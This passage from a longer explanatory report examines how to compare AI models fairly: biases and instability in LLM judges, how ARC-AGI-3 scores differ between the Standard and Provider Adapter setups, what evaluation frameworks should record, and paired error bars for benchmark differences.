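| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | +17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | +13 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | -4 points (not significant) |

The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth. GPT-6 Luna did not favour GPT models and gave Anthropic's models far more support than the voters did. It ran with reasoning off, which may explain its poor agreement with the voters. Where the larger Claude judges differ from the voters, the judges may still be right, because the voters may care more about presentation than correctness.

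*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compared ten models on Arena-Hard, with judges that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models. Gemini's ranking differed from Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the order of about 8 of the 45 pairs of models, and from Claude Sonnet 4.6's on about 13. Gemini ranked itself above Qwen3 235B, while all three Claude judges put Qwen first. A length limit had cut off some answers, which may have added to the disagreement. The judges' rankings were much closer on AlpacaEval.

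Rankings can also stay nearly the same when the judge changes. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of agents on financial tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge left the order of 13 models almost unchanged, with a Spearman correlation of 0.989. Code calculates some of FinTrace's measures, which probably helped keep the order stable. But in *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on which of five judges graded them.

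Scores tend to be more fragile than rankings, as *Omni-Persona* (2026) also found. In Ayyagari's tests, the average MT-Bench score was 9.58 with Gemini as the judge and 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Readers can therefore learn little about which model is better by comparing an 8.5 from one study with a 9 from another, unless both used the same judge.

### What a second judge adds

A tester without human votes may repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs of models where human voters had a clear preference. As judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the remaining one, so requiring them to agree changed none of the results.

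GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with it left verdicts on only eight pairs, seven of them correct. A second judge can therefore expose a bad judge, but agreement between two judges is weak evidence that both are right. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which, when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time.

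*CyclicJudge* proposes rotating the grading among several judges. This dilutes the bias of any one judge but not a bias they share.

### A preference for related models

Google sells models used as judges, but it warns in its guidance on auditing judges that they may give related models higher scores, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

Such favouritism is hard to measure because a judge's own model family may actually give better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing different judges' assessments of the same model. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from a Qwen judge and 54.4% from judges of three other families, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Judges from all four open families in the study favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

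Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. The judges gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect shrank by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused it.

Some reports of favouritism are probably wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) checked findings of self-preference against a baseline for other kinds of judging error, and only 51% remained statistically significant. Garg (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, 2026) found that models grading stories had only a slight preference for their own family.

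The usual correction is to choose a judge from a family that is not in the comparison. Using a more capable judge does not replace this step, since *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger judges often showed more self-preference. Even a judge from a different family may be biased, because *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) showed that judges also favour models trained on data the judges generated. A GPT judge might therefore favour another company's open-weight model if that model was trained on GPT's answers.

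Another approach is to hide which model wrote an answer. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced the bias by replacing a few words with synonyms, but the bias returned when they tried to remove the differences in style more completely.

### The order of the answers

Awuni and colleagues' judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time when the two answers swapped places. Random choices would differ only half the time, so the order of the answers must have influenced these judges to some extent. Gemma 2 was the worst, at 78.8%. All four model families date from 2024, and newer judges do better. Han and Kim's were consistent in 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons.

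The standard correction is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This cancels a preference for the first answer but doubles the number of judgments. It also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs, so two models can look closer than they are.

### Length and layout

GPT-4o changed its verdict in 36.6% of cases when researchers altered the length of an answer, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list changed the verdict about as often. The researchers built their method from cases where human and model judgments differed, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

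The direction of length bias varies by judge. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral on average. Changing the judge could therefore help or hurt a model that writes long answers. Soumik also found that layout mattered more than answer order, and that most judges preferred formatted text to plain prose.

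AlpacaEval's official leaderboard corrects for length by estimating what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. In one of Ayyagari's comparisons, three judges preferred Qwen3 235B to Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude's answers were 43% shorter, and Ayyagari concluded that length had confounded the result. In another, Qwen3 Next 80B stayed ahead of the larger Qwen3 235B after the correction, so length did not explain its lead. The correction can go too far when a longer answer is better because it contains more.

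### A judge that changes or disappears

Fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to 0 does not make its verdicts fully repeatable. When Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on the same Arena-Hard answers, 4.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts differed between two runs, compared with 0.13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The errors mostly cancelled out, and the top five models in Gemini's ranking were the same in every run. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and a published estimate of the variation. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a judge whose verdict changed on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0.

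A new version of a judge causes larger shifts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders. Ayyagari had planned a similar comparison with an older Gemini model, but the cloud platform withdrew it during the study. If a provider retires a judge, the tester can regrade every model's saved answers with its successor, but cannot safely add a model graded by the successor to the old table.

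### Closed or open judges

The accuracy results give little reason to pay for the most expensive closed judge. In Soumik's tests, with the same bias corrections applied to both models, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per verdict and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. On LMArena votes, Gemma was as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Flash and cheaper.

The main advantage of an open judge model is that the tester can keep a copy of it and examine the probabilities behind a verdict. However, Lushtaku and colleagues accessed their judge, Gemma, through OpenRouter, so it was more liable to change than a copy on their own server.

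A saved copy of Gemma is a sensible first choice for comparing GPT and Claude, but a poor one for a comparison that includes Gemini, because Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human verdicts on the task itself to see which judge agrees with people. That seems a better use of money than buying thousands more verdicts from an unchecked judge. In their study, GPT-6 Luna's verdicts did not settle on the voters' preference for 16 of 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

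### Tests that need no judge

Code can grade answers that have a checkable result. GPQA Diamond asks for a letter and AIME for a number, while SWE-bench Verified runs tests on the repaired software. *Autoevals* includes graders for exact matches, numerical differences and JSON, and *FinTrace* uses code to check which tools an agent called and how many steps it wasted. These graders aren't biased toward any provider, but they can still parse an answer incorrectly if its format is unexpected.

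Many tasks mix the two kinds of grading. If a model has to summarise a complaint in under 100 words and include the order number, code can check the length and the number, and only the quality of the summary needs a judge. *Beyond Leaderboards* uses judges only where code can't grade the answer. This saves money, since in one of its tests the judges cost more than twice as much as the work they were grading.

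## ARC-AGI-3: the same model under two test setups

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how a model acts over many turns. Its software counts the levels a model finishes and the actions it takes, so no judge model affects the result. Even so, the leading model in November 2026 was either OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, depending on the test setup.

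ARC Prize uses two setups. The Standard setup is the same for every model. The Provider Adapter uses features a model's provider built for long tasks. It therefore does more than the model adapters in other frameworks, which mainly translate requests.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
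| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% | 47.7 |

Most of these figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports results that ARC Prize released on December 4. Fable's score of 97.72% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not list the test setup. The table's figures for the other two models match their Provider Adapter scores, so Fable's score probably comes from that setup too.

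### What the games ask of a model

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes games in which the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours on each turn and chooses one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work out what counts as winning by trying actions and watching what changes, then plan how to get there.

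Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so that a model cannot rely on knowledge from outside the game. Each game waits for the model's move, so slow models are not at a disadvantage.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Reasoning does not count as an action, however long it takes. The score seems to stop at 100%, because some models need far fewer actions than people do. On the 25 public games, GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer actions than the baseline, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

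People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### What each setup lets the model remember

A model behind an API receives only what is in each request, plus anything the provider has stored for it. So in a game that takes hundreds of moves, the test setup determines how much of the earlier play the model has access to.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official setup as it was in July. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but the setup discarded its private reasoning after every action. The setup also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character or more per cell, at most 42 frames fit. In a long game, the first frames dropped would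 come from the early levels, which are meant to teach the player how the game works.

If a model infers on move 12 that touching a red tile opens a gate, it can use that fact on move 13 under the Standard setup only if it wrote the fact down or can infer it again from the record. The Provider Adapter gives the model its earlier reasoning back, in a form the tester can't read. When the conversation becomes too long, a process called compaction condenses it so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

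OpenAI tried these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol through its Responses interface. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, under both setups on its semi-private games, which are separate from the 25 public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

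| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort changed the score by 45 points under the Standard setup and by only three with the Provider Adapter. This may be because the model has to work out the game again on every turn under the Standard setup, which takes more reasoning each time.

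Under the Standard setup, the model scored twice as high with reasoning off as with low reasoning effort. With reasoning off, it may have worked through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the setup keeps, rather than in hidden reasoning, which the setup discards.

GPT-6 Astra also developed a shorthand for its notes. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

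### The case for one setup

ARC Prize keeps the Standard setup because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, so extra help from a provider can't explain why one model plays better than another. With the Provider Adapter, the score also reflects the provider's methods for storing and condensing information. The tester can't inspect the stored reasoning and has to trust that it contains only what the model worked out during the game.

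The setup can also account for much of a model's score. In a Hacker News comment, westurner quotes the makers of the Schema setup, who report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on those games with the official setup. Anyone can study the public games while building a setup, so some of the improvement may not carry over to unseen games. If ARC Prize accepted any setup on its main leaderboard, the ranking could end up comparing setups more than models.

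A rule that allowed only general-purpose setups would be hard to enforce. Soon after the test's launch, the company Symbolica published a high score. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv pointed out that the setup did not qualify for the official leaderboard, but that its developers said it was not specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. With one fixed setup, ARC Prize doesn't have to settle such arguments for every entry.

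The best defence of the Standard setup may be that keeping good notes is a useful ability. An agent that hands a half-finished job to a colleague, or to a model from another company, can't hand over its encrypted reasoning. ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. Fable's lead in this setup suggests that it writes better notes or needs them less.

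### The case for each model's own setup

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, keep that reasoning. Under the Standard setup, the model has to work without it, which it rarely does in training or in OpenAI's products. A low score may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the model will perform for customers.

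The comparison with people also favours the Provider Adapter. The human testers who set the baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. They would surely have needed more actions if they had forgotten it after every move and had to rely on brief notes.

Using the same setup for every model can also affect some models' scores more than others. Replacing the Standard setup added about 17 points to Fable's score, 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. Fable had less room to improve, but its gain was the smallest even as a share of the points each model had left to gain. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize has also reworded its shared prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward and to explain that the last action the model mentions will be the one that counts. A model that had not guessed these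 things could have scored lower under the old wording.

The setup also makes it hard to judge the size of a lead. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's stronger logical reasoning. OpenAI published its experiment within days. If retained reasoning and compaction had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's official score by the same factor as its public one, it would have reached about 22%. That could easily have cut the lead from 22 points to about eight. Opus 5 would still have been ahead, and it might have improved too, so ARC Prize may well have been right about which model reasoned better.

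OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the Responses interface. It also recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests that use the settings from its own products, which may not suit a competitor's model. However, ARC Prize, which designed the Standard setup, has published results for GPT-6 Astra that also support the argument.

### Publishing both scores

ARC Prize decided in September to put both scores on its leaderboard and label the setup for each. It uses one score to compare models under the same conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. OpenAI makes much the same distinction in its guidance for outside evaluators.

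The compromise helps only readers who see both numbers. OpenAI writes in the opening passage of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and does not mention the 62.7% there. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit. Retained reasoning and compaction took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9% must come from a better model. The Provider Adapter let Astra use its own earlier reasoning but did not tell it how to play.

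Even ARC Prize's *Results* table gives only one score per model. A reader who saw only this table would find Fable 5.2 behind GPT-6.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and could not tell that it beats GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard setup.

The Provider Adapter scores are also now too close to the maximum to separate the best models. The semi-private set has 55 games, so if each game counts equally, the 2.3 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 equal little more than one game. The Standard setup still produces large gaps, but part of each gap reflects how well a model plays without its earlier reasoning, so neither column establishes which model is better at learning an unfamiliar game.

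Which score is more useful to a customer depends on the software they will use with the model. If a company's agent keeps the model's reasoning between steps, the Provider Adapter score is more relevant, and ARC-AGI-3 gives the company little reason to choose between these models. If the software discards that reasoning, perhaps because it uses an older interface or switches providers during a task, Fable's 11-point lead is more relevant, but the company would probably gain more by fixing the software than by changing models.

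### How much comes from the model and how much from the setup

ARC-AGI-3 offers unusually clear evidence on how far scores can be compared, because several pairs of its results differ in only one respect, though one pair also differs in reasoning effort.

| Change | Kept the same | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Standard setup | +54.9 points |
| Standard to Provider Adapter | GPT-6 Astra, best effort level for each setup | +37.2 points |
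| Gemini 4 Argon to Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard setup | +31.4 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Claude Fable 5.2 | Provider Adapter | +0.3 points |
| Official setup to retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | +25.0 points |

The model and the test setup do not contribute fixed shares of the score. Changing the model produces both the largest and the smallest change in the table. A better setup helps most when the model is good enough to use the extra information but has not yet reached the maximum score. A weak model may gain little from keeping its earlier reasoning if that reasoning was mostly wrong.

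The test setup affects results more on ARC-AGI-3 than on many agent tests. In Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, changing the program around the agent moved results by at most 15%. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent repairing software can reopen a file it has forgotten. In ARC-AGI-3, much of what the model needs is its own understanding of the rules, and if it loses that, it may have to take more actions to regain it.

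The reasoning effort setting can change how models rank, even on a broad collection of tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable leads only at its maximum effort. At the "xhigh" setting, which he considers more reasonable, the leaders tie at 62.

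A leaderboard can make such differences visible by listing each setup as its own entry. The Open Agent Leaderboard does this on Hugging Face. Its *OpenAI Solo* page is for reporting the results of one setup, OpenAI's software kit for building single agents that use tools. If a leaderboard records the setup and the model separately, and runs each setup with several models, readers can see whether a high score comes from the model or from a setup that helps every model.

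### Better memory without a provider's help

A shared setup can still give the model a good memory. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition with a method that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets it search the record with code. This could work with any model that can write code, and the tester could read the record, unlike encrypted reasoning. The method would not restore the model's private reasoning, but the model could check any theory against the whole history of the game.

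Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* also suggests that a high score does not require a setup made for the test. The company says it used the same minimal software its customers use for their own agents. The company is advertising that software, so an independent run would be more convincing.

Letting a model run code changes what the games measure. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside setup with a sandbox for running programs. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find its way, then others to fight and to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

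Open-weight models may benefit especially from a setup built around code. In the *Results* table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. But ARC Prize reported that the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition went to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, although entrants could build software specifically for these games and Astra had no such help. According to Faisal, all the winning entries can run offline.

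## What a framework needs to compare models fairly

No open-source framework covers every kind of model and test that a comparison across companies may need. The table compares the frameworks described so far with two others, HELM and OpenCompass. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) created HELM, one of the three programs that produced conflicting MMLU scores in 2023. OpenCompass, which began at Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes more than 100 datasets and adapters for most large providers.

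| Framework | Closed models | Hosted open models | Local checkpoints | Likelihood tests | Agent tests | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Evals (2023) | Yes | Through Together AI or a custom adapter | With a custom adapter | No | With a custom adapter | OpenAI, with little recent activity |
| Promptfoo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy |
| LM Evaluation Harness | Written answers only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | EleutherAI |
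| Inspect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perplexity only, through vLLM | Yes | UK AISI and Meridian Labs |
| gBench | Probably, through a compatible endpoint | Through a compatible endpoint | Through vLLM or Ollama | No known support | Yes | Google |
| JudgeArena | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | OpenEuroLLM |
| HELM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Not a listed feature | Volunteers |
| OpenCompass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly on local models | Through AgentCompass | Shanghai AI Laboratory and contributors |

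HELM is now a risky choice for a new project. It entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time, but nobody will add features to the software or tests to its leaderboards. The maintainers also warn that providers may change their interfaces in ways that break HELM's tests and models.

OpenCompass is more active. Its *Model Configuration Overview* has example settings for GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini, as well as for local weights. Some OpenCompass tests are named for their scoring method. In the *quick start*, for instance, `winograd_ppl` scores by likelihood and `siqa_gen` grades written answers. Agent tests run in a companion program, AgentCompass, which OpenCompass released on September 30, 2026.

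A tester with a mixed set of models could use Inspect for written answers and agents, and the LM Evaluation Harness for base models. Whether the scores can be compared then depends on how the software divides the work among tests, adapters, graders and logs.

### Tests that name no interface

A test should describe the task and leave out everything that belongs to a particular interface, such as message roles or logit bias. A neutral test item might look like this:

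```yaml
id: chem-0412
question: "Which of these compounds is the strongest acid?"
options: ["ethanol", "phenol", "acetic acid", "water"]
answer: "acetic acid"
group: acids
requires: []
prefers: [seed]
output_budget: 32000
```

Separate code, like OpenAI's Solvers, can turn a multiple-choice item with four options into a lettered question for a chat model or into four likelihood requests, one for each option, for a completions endpoint.

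The drawback of storing items in a neutral format is that published scores often depend on the exact wording of the original prompt. In March 2026, OpenCompass added a template that passes a benchmark's own prompts to the model without reformatting them. A framework could store the original prompt alongside the neutral item and log which one it used.

In agent tests, the program that runs the agent can affect the score as much as the model does, so a framework also needs to separate the two. AgentCompass separates the model, the benchmark, the agent program and the environment, so a tester can run the same benchmark with Claude Code and then with Codex.

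### Adapters that declare what they support

Each adapter should list what a model can do through a given endpoint, such as call tools, accept a seed or return log-probabilities for supplied text. Before the first question, the framework would compare this list with the test's `requires` field and stop if anything was missing. Without this check, a framework can score a model on a test that the endpoint doesn't support, as with Lighteval's proposed minus-infinity scores for GPT-4o and Claude.

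In HELM's *Adding New Clients*, a new model's entry includes a tag for full functionality, while other text models carry a tag for partial functionality. The second tag doesn't specify which functions are missing. A list of the functions each model supports at each endpoint would be more useful, since GPT-6 Luna can reason and call tools together through one of OpenAI's interfaces but not the other.

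If the framework stopped whenever a model didn't support a setting, it would rule out most comparisons. Claude, for example, doesn't accept a seed, but most tests are still useful without one. The item above therefore separates `requires` from `prefers`. When a model doesn't support a preferred setting, the framework would run the test without it and log that it was missing for that model.

Declarations also go out of date, so the adapter should send a few trial requests before a long run. These show at once whether log-probabilities are missing. It is harder to catch an endpoint that ignores the reasoning-effort setting without returning an error, as one route to gpt-oss does. To check for this, the tester can ask the same questions at two effort levels and see whether the number of reasoning tokens changes.

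The log should record the values sent in the request, because a configuration file can be misleading. In OpenCompass, for instance, a test's output limit overrides the one in the model's settings. Someone who read only the model's file could think the model had 131,072 tokens for its answer when the test's limit was far lower.

### Grading after generation

A framework should save every reply before it grades any of them, so that a tester can regrade them later, as Arora and colleagues did.

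Saving replies matters most when they are expensive to generate. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attempt at PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce machine-learning papers, cost about $400 per paper in API charges with OpenAI's o1. Grading cost $66 per paper with o3-mini as the judge and would have cost about $830 with o1. With saved replies, a team could grade everything with o3-mini and use o1 on a sample.

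Testers also need to be able to tell saved replies from errors. OpenCompass lets them replace a chosen HTTP error with fixed text, which then goes to the grader as though the model had written it. Its documentation recommends this for predictable refusals and warns against it for rate limits or service faults. However, a provider may use the same error code for a blocked question and a badly formed request. Saving the original error next to the replacement text would let testers tell these two cases apart and would help prevent another result like GPT-5.4's 0.3% on SecEval.

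### A judge the tester can replace

A framework can let the tester specify the judge on the command line like any other model, as JudgeArena does. The tester should be able to name several judges, because rerunning one judge reveals only part of the uncertainty. Ayyagari examined 15 pairs of models with an expected winner. The expected model won in every rerun of the main judge for 12 pairs, but it won with every judge in the study for only eight.

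A small pilot can show whether extra judges are worth the money. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 answers from a safety test. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and their disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself.

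Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the money was better spent on more questions.

### A record that explains the score

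Each entry in the table belongs in the log because of a case where missing information would have led to a wrong conclusion.

| What to record | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | DeepSeek answers requests for a retired model with a newer one |
| Host, server software and precision | An old version of vLLM cost gpt-oss-120b 13 points on Azure |
| Prompt as sent | Missing markers broke most of Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM |
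| Settings sent and settings dropped | A temperature of 0 may reach a local Llama but not Claude |
| Test and framework versions | MLE-bench's time limit changed between versions |
| Refusals, errors and cut-off replies | A line break gave Qwen3.6 a score of 0.0% |
| Tokens and cost | Two agents can reach the same accuracy at different prices |

For a closed model, the "prompt as sent" can include only the messages.

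HELM's way of naming models is worth copying, though a separate field for the host would make it clearer. In HELM's *Adding New Models*, a model's name starts with its creator, and the name for each way of running it starts with the host. Google's Gemma 2 9B is `google/gemma-2-9b-it`, and the copy on Together AI is `together/gemma-2-9b-it`. But the local copy is also called `google/gemma-2-9b-it`, so that name does not show where the model ran.

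### Sharing results in one format

Frameworks save their logs in different formats, which makes it laborious to combine results from two of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched a common format called Every Eval Ever in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a file for each run with four blocks of information:

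- The source block identifies who ran the test and whether they also developed the model.
- The model block names the model and has fields for the host and the inference server.
- The configuration block holds settings such as temperature and the output limit.
- The results block holds the scores, their uncertainty, and whether a lower number is better.

A second, optional file holds the individual questions, replies and marks. It can store single answers, conversations, or an agent's full sequence of tool calls. Converters translate logs from HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect.

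By May 4, 2026, the project's database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Other projects have begun to use the format. In *Cross-project result envelope tracking*, the Drupal project, which develops a system for building websites, chose it for its AI tools. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. The method uses Hugging Face's Community Evals, which InfoQ (2026) described as a beta feature that reads results from small files in a model's repository.

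A shared format cannot recover information that nobody recorded. In more than 98% of the runs in the database, the host is missing or marked as unknown. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature. About 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a site for research papers, and a paper's table of scores rarely includes such details. The designers accepted incomplete records, which was probably the only way to collect so many. As a result, most of the records can't support a careful comparison between providers.

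Conversion can also introduce errors. If a question in a log from the LM Evaluation Harness has no numerical score, the converter gives it 0 and marks the answer wrong. A technical failure can then look like a model's mistake, so a tester who compares converted files should check the originals for unscored questions. Model names are also inconsistent. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear separately among the database's 25 most tested models, with about 600 runs each.

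The format is most useful when the records include individual answers. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared each answer with HELM's published one. On one test, the two runs had used different questions from the same dataset. On another, the published replies from EleutherAI's Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new replies contained text and scored a few points. The averages alone would have shown that the results differed, but not why. Even the full records were not always enough to identify the cause when server details were missing.

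### Comparing two models on the same questions

Individual answers also allow a more precise comparison. Suppose model A answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 78%. The two scores are compatible with many patterns of agreement, and this is one of them:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 730 | 70 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 |

The 880 questions on which the models did equally well don't affect the difference between their scores. A answered 70 questions correctly that B missed, and B answered 50 that A missed, so A leads by 20 questions, or 2.0 percentage points.

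Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error of this lead from the difference between the two models' marks on each question. If A alone is correct on *a* questions, B alone on *b*, and there are *n* in total, the paired standard error is:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{a+b}{n} - \left(\frac{a-b}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 - 0.0004}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

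A tester who has only the two averages would usually treat the scores as independent:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.78 \times 0.22}{1000}} \approx 0.018$$

The standard error is 1.1 points with pairing and 1.8 without. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, so it runs from -0.1 to 4.1 points with pairing and from -1.6 to 5.6 without. Both intervals include zero, so the tester cannot yet conclude that A is better. If the same pattern continued, about 1,150 questions would be enough to exclude zero with pairing, compared with nearly 3,200 without it.

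Pairing helps because the same questions are hard for most models. If the tester happens to draw an easy set, both scores rise and the difference between them barely changes.

The tester cannot calculate the paired error from the averages alone. If there had been 200 questions that only A answered correctly and 180 that only B did, the scores would still have been 80% and 78%, but the error would have been 1.9 points. To know which pattern occurred, the tester needs both models' marks on every question, with an identifier that matches the questions across the two logs. Miller notes that the correlation between the two sets of marks would also be enough (it is 0.64 in the first pattern). But each pair of models needs its own correlation, and 20 models form 190 pairs, so publishing the marks is simpler.

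*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rough substitute for readers who lack them. Across many tests and pairs of models, the paired error of a difference was usually close to the ordinary error of one model's score. Using that ordinary error as the estimate gives 1.3 points in the example, which is closer to the true 1.1 than the unpaired figure is.

Running each question several times can reduce the error further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing, and by about eight with it. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together lower this to between two and four points. To choose the number of repetitions, Abbas and colleagues first run 100 questions ten times each, then compare how much the marks vary within a question with how much the average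 marks vary between questions. Once repetition has made the error from variation within questions small compared with the error from variation between them, further repetitions add little.

Some tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage, which provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. The `group` field in the sample item would let a framework correct for this automatically.

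### What the error bar leaves out

The 1.1-point error covers only the variation between questions and, in part, the randomness of the answers. Every question in the example reached model B through the same host, with the same template and settings. If a fault in the host, template or settings lowers B's score by two points, it affects all the data and the formula can't detect it.

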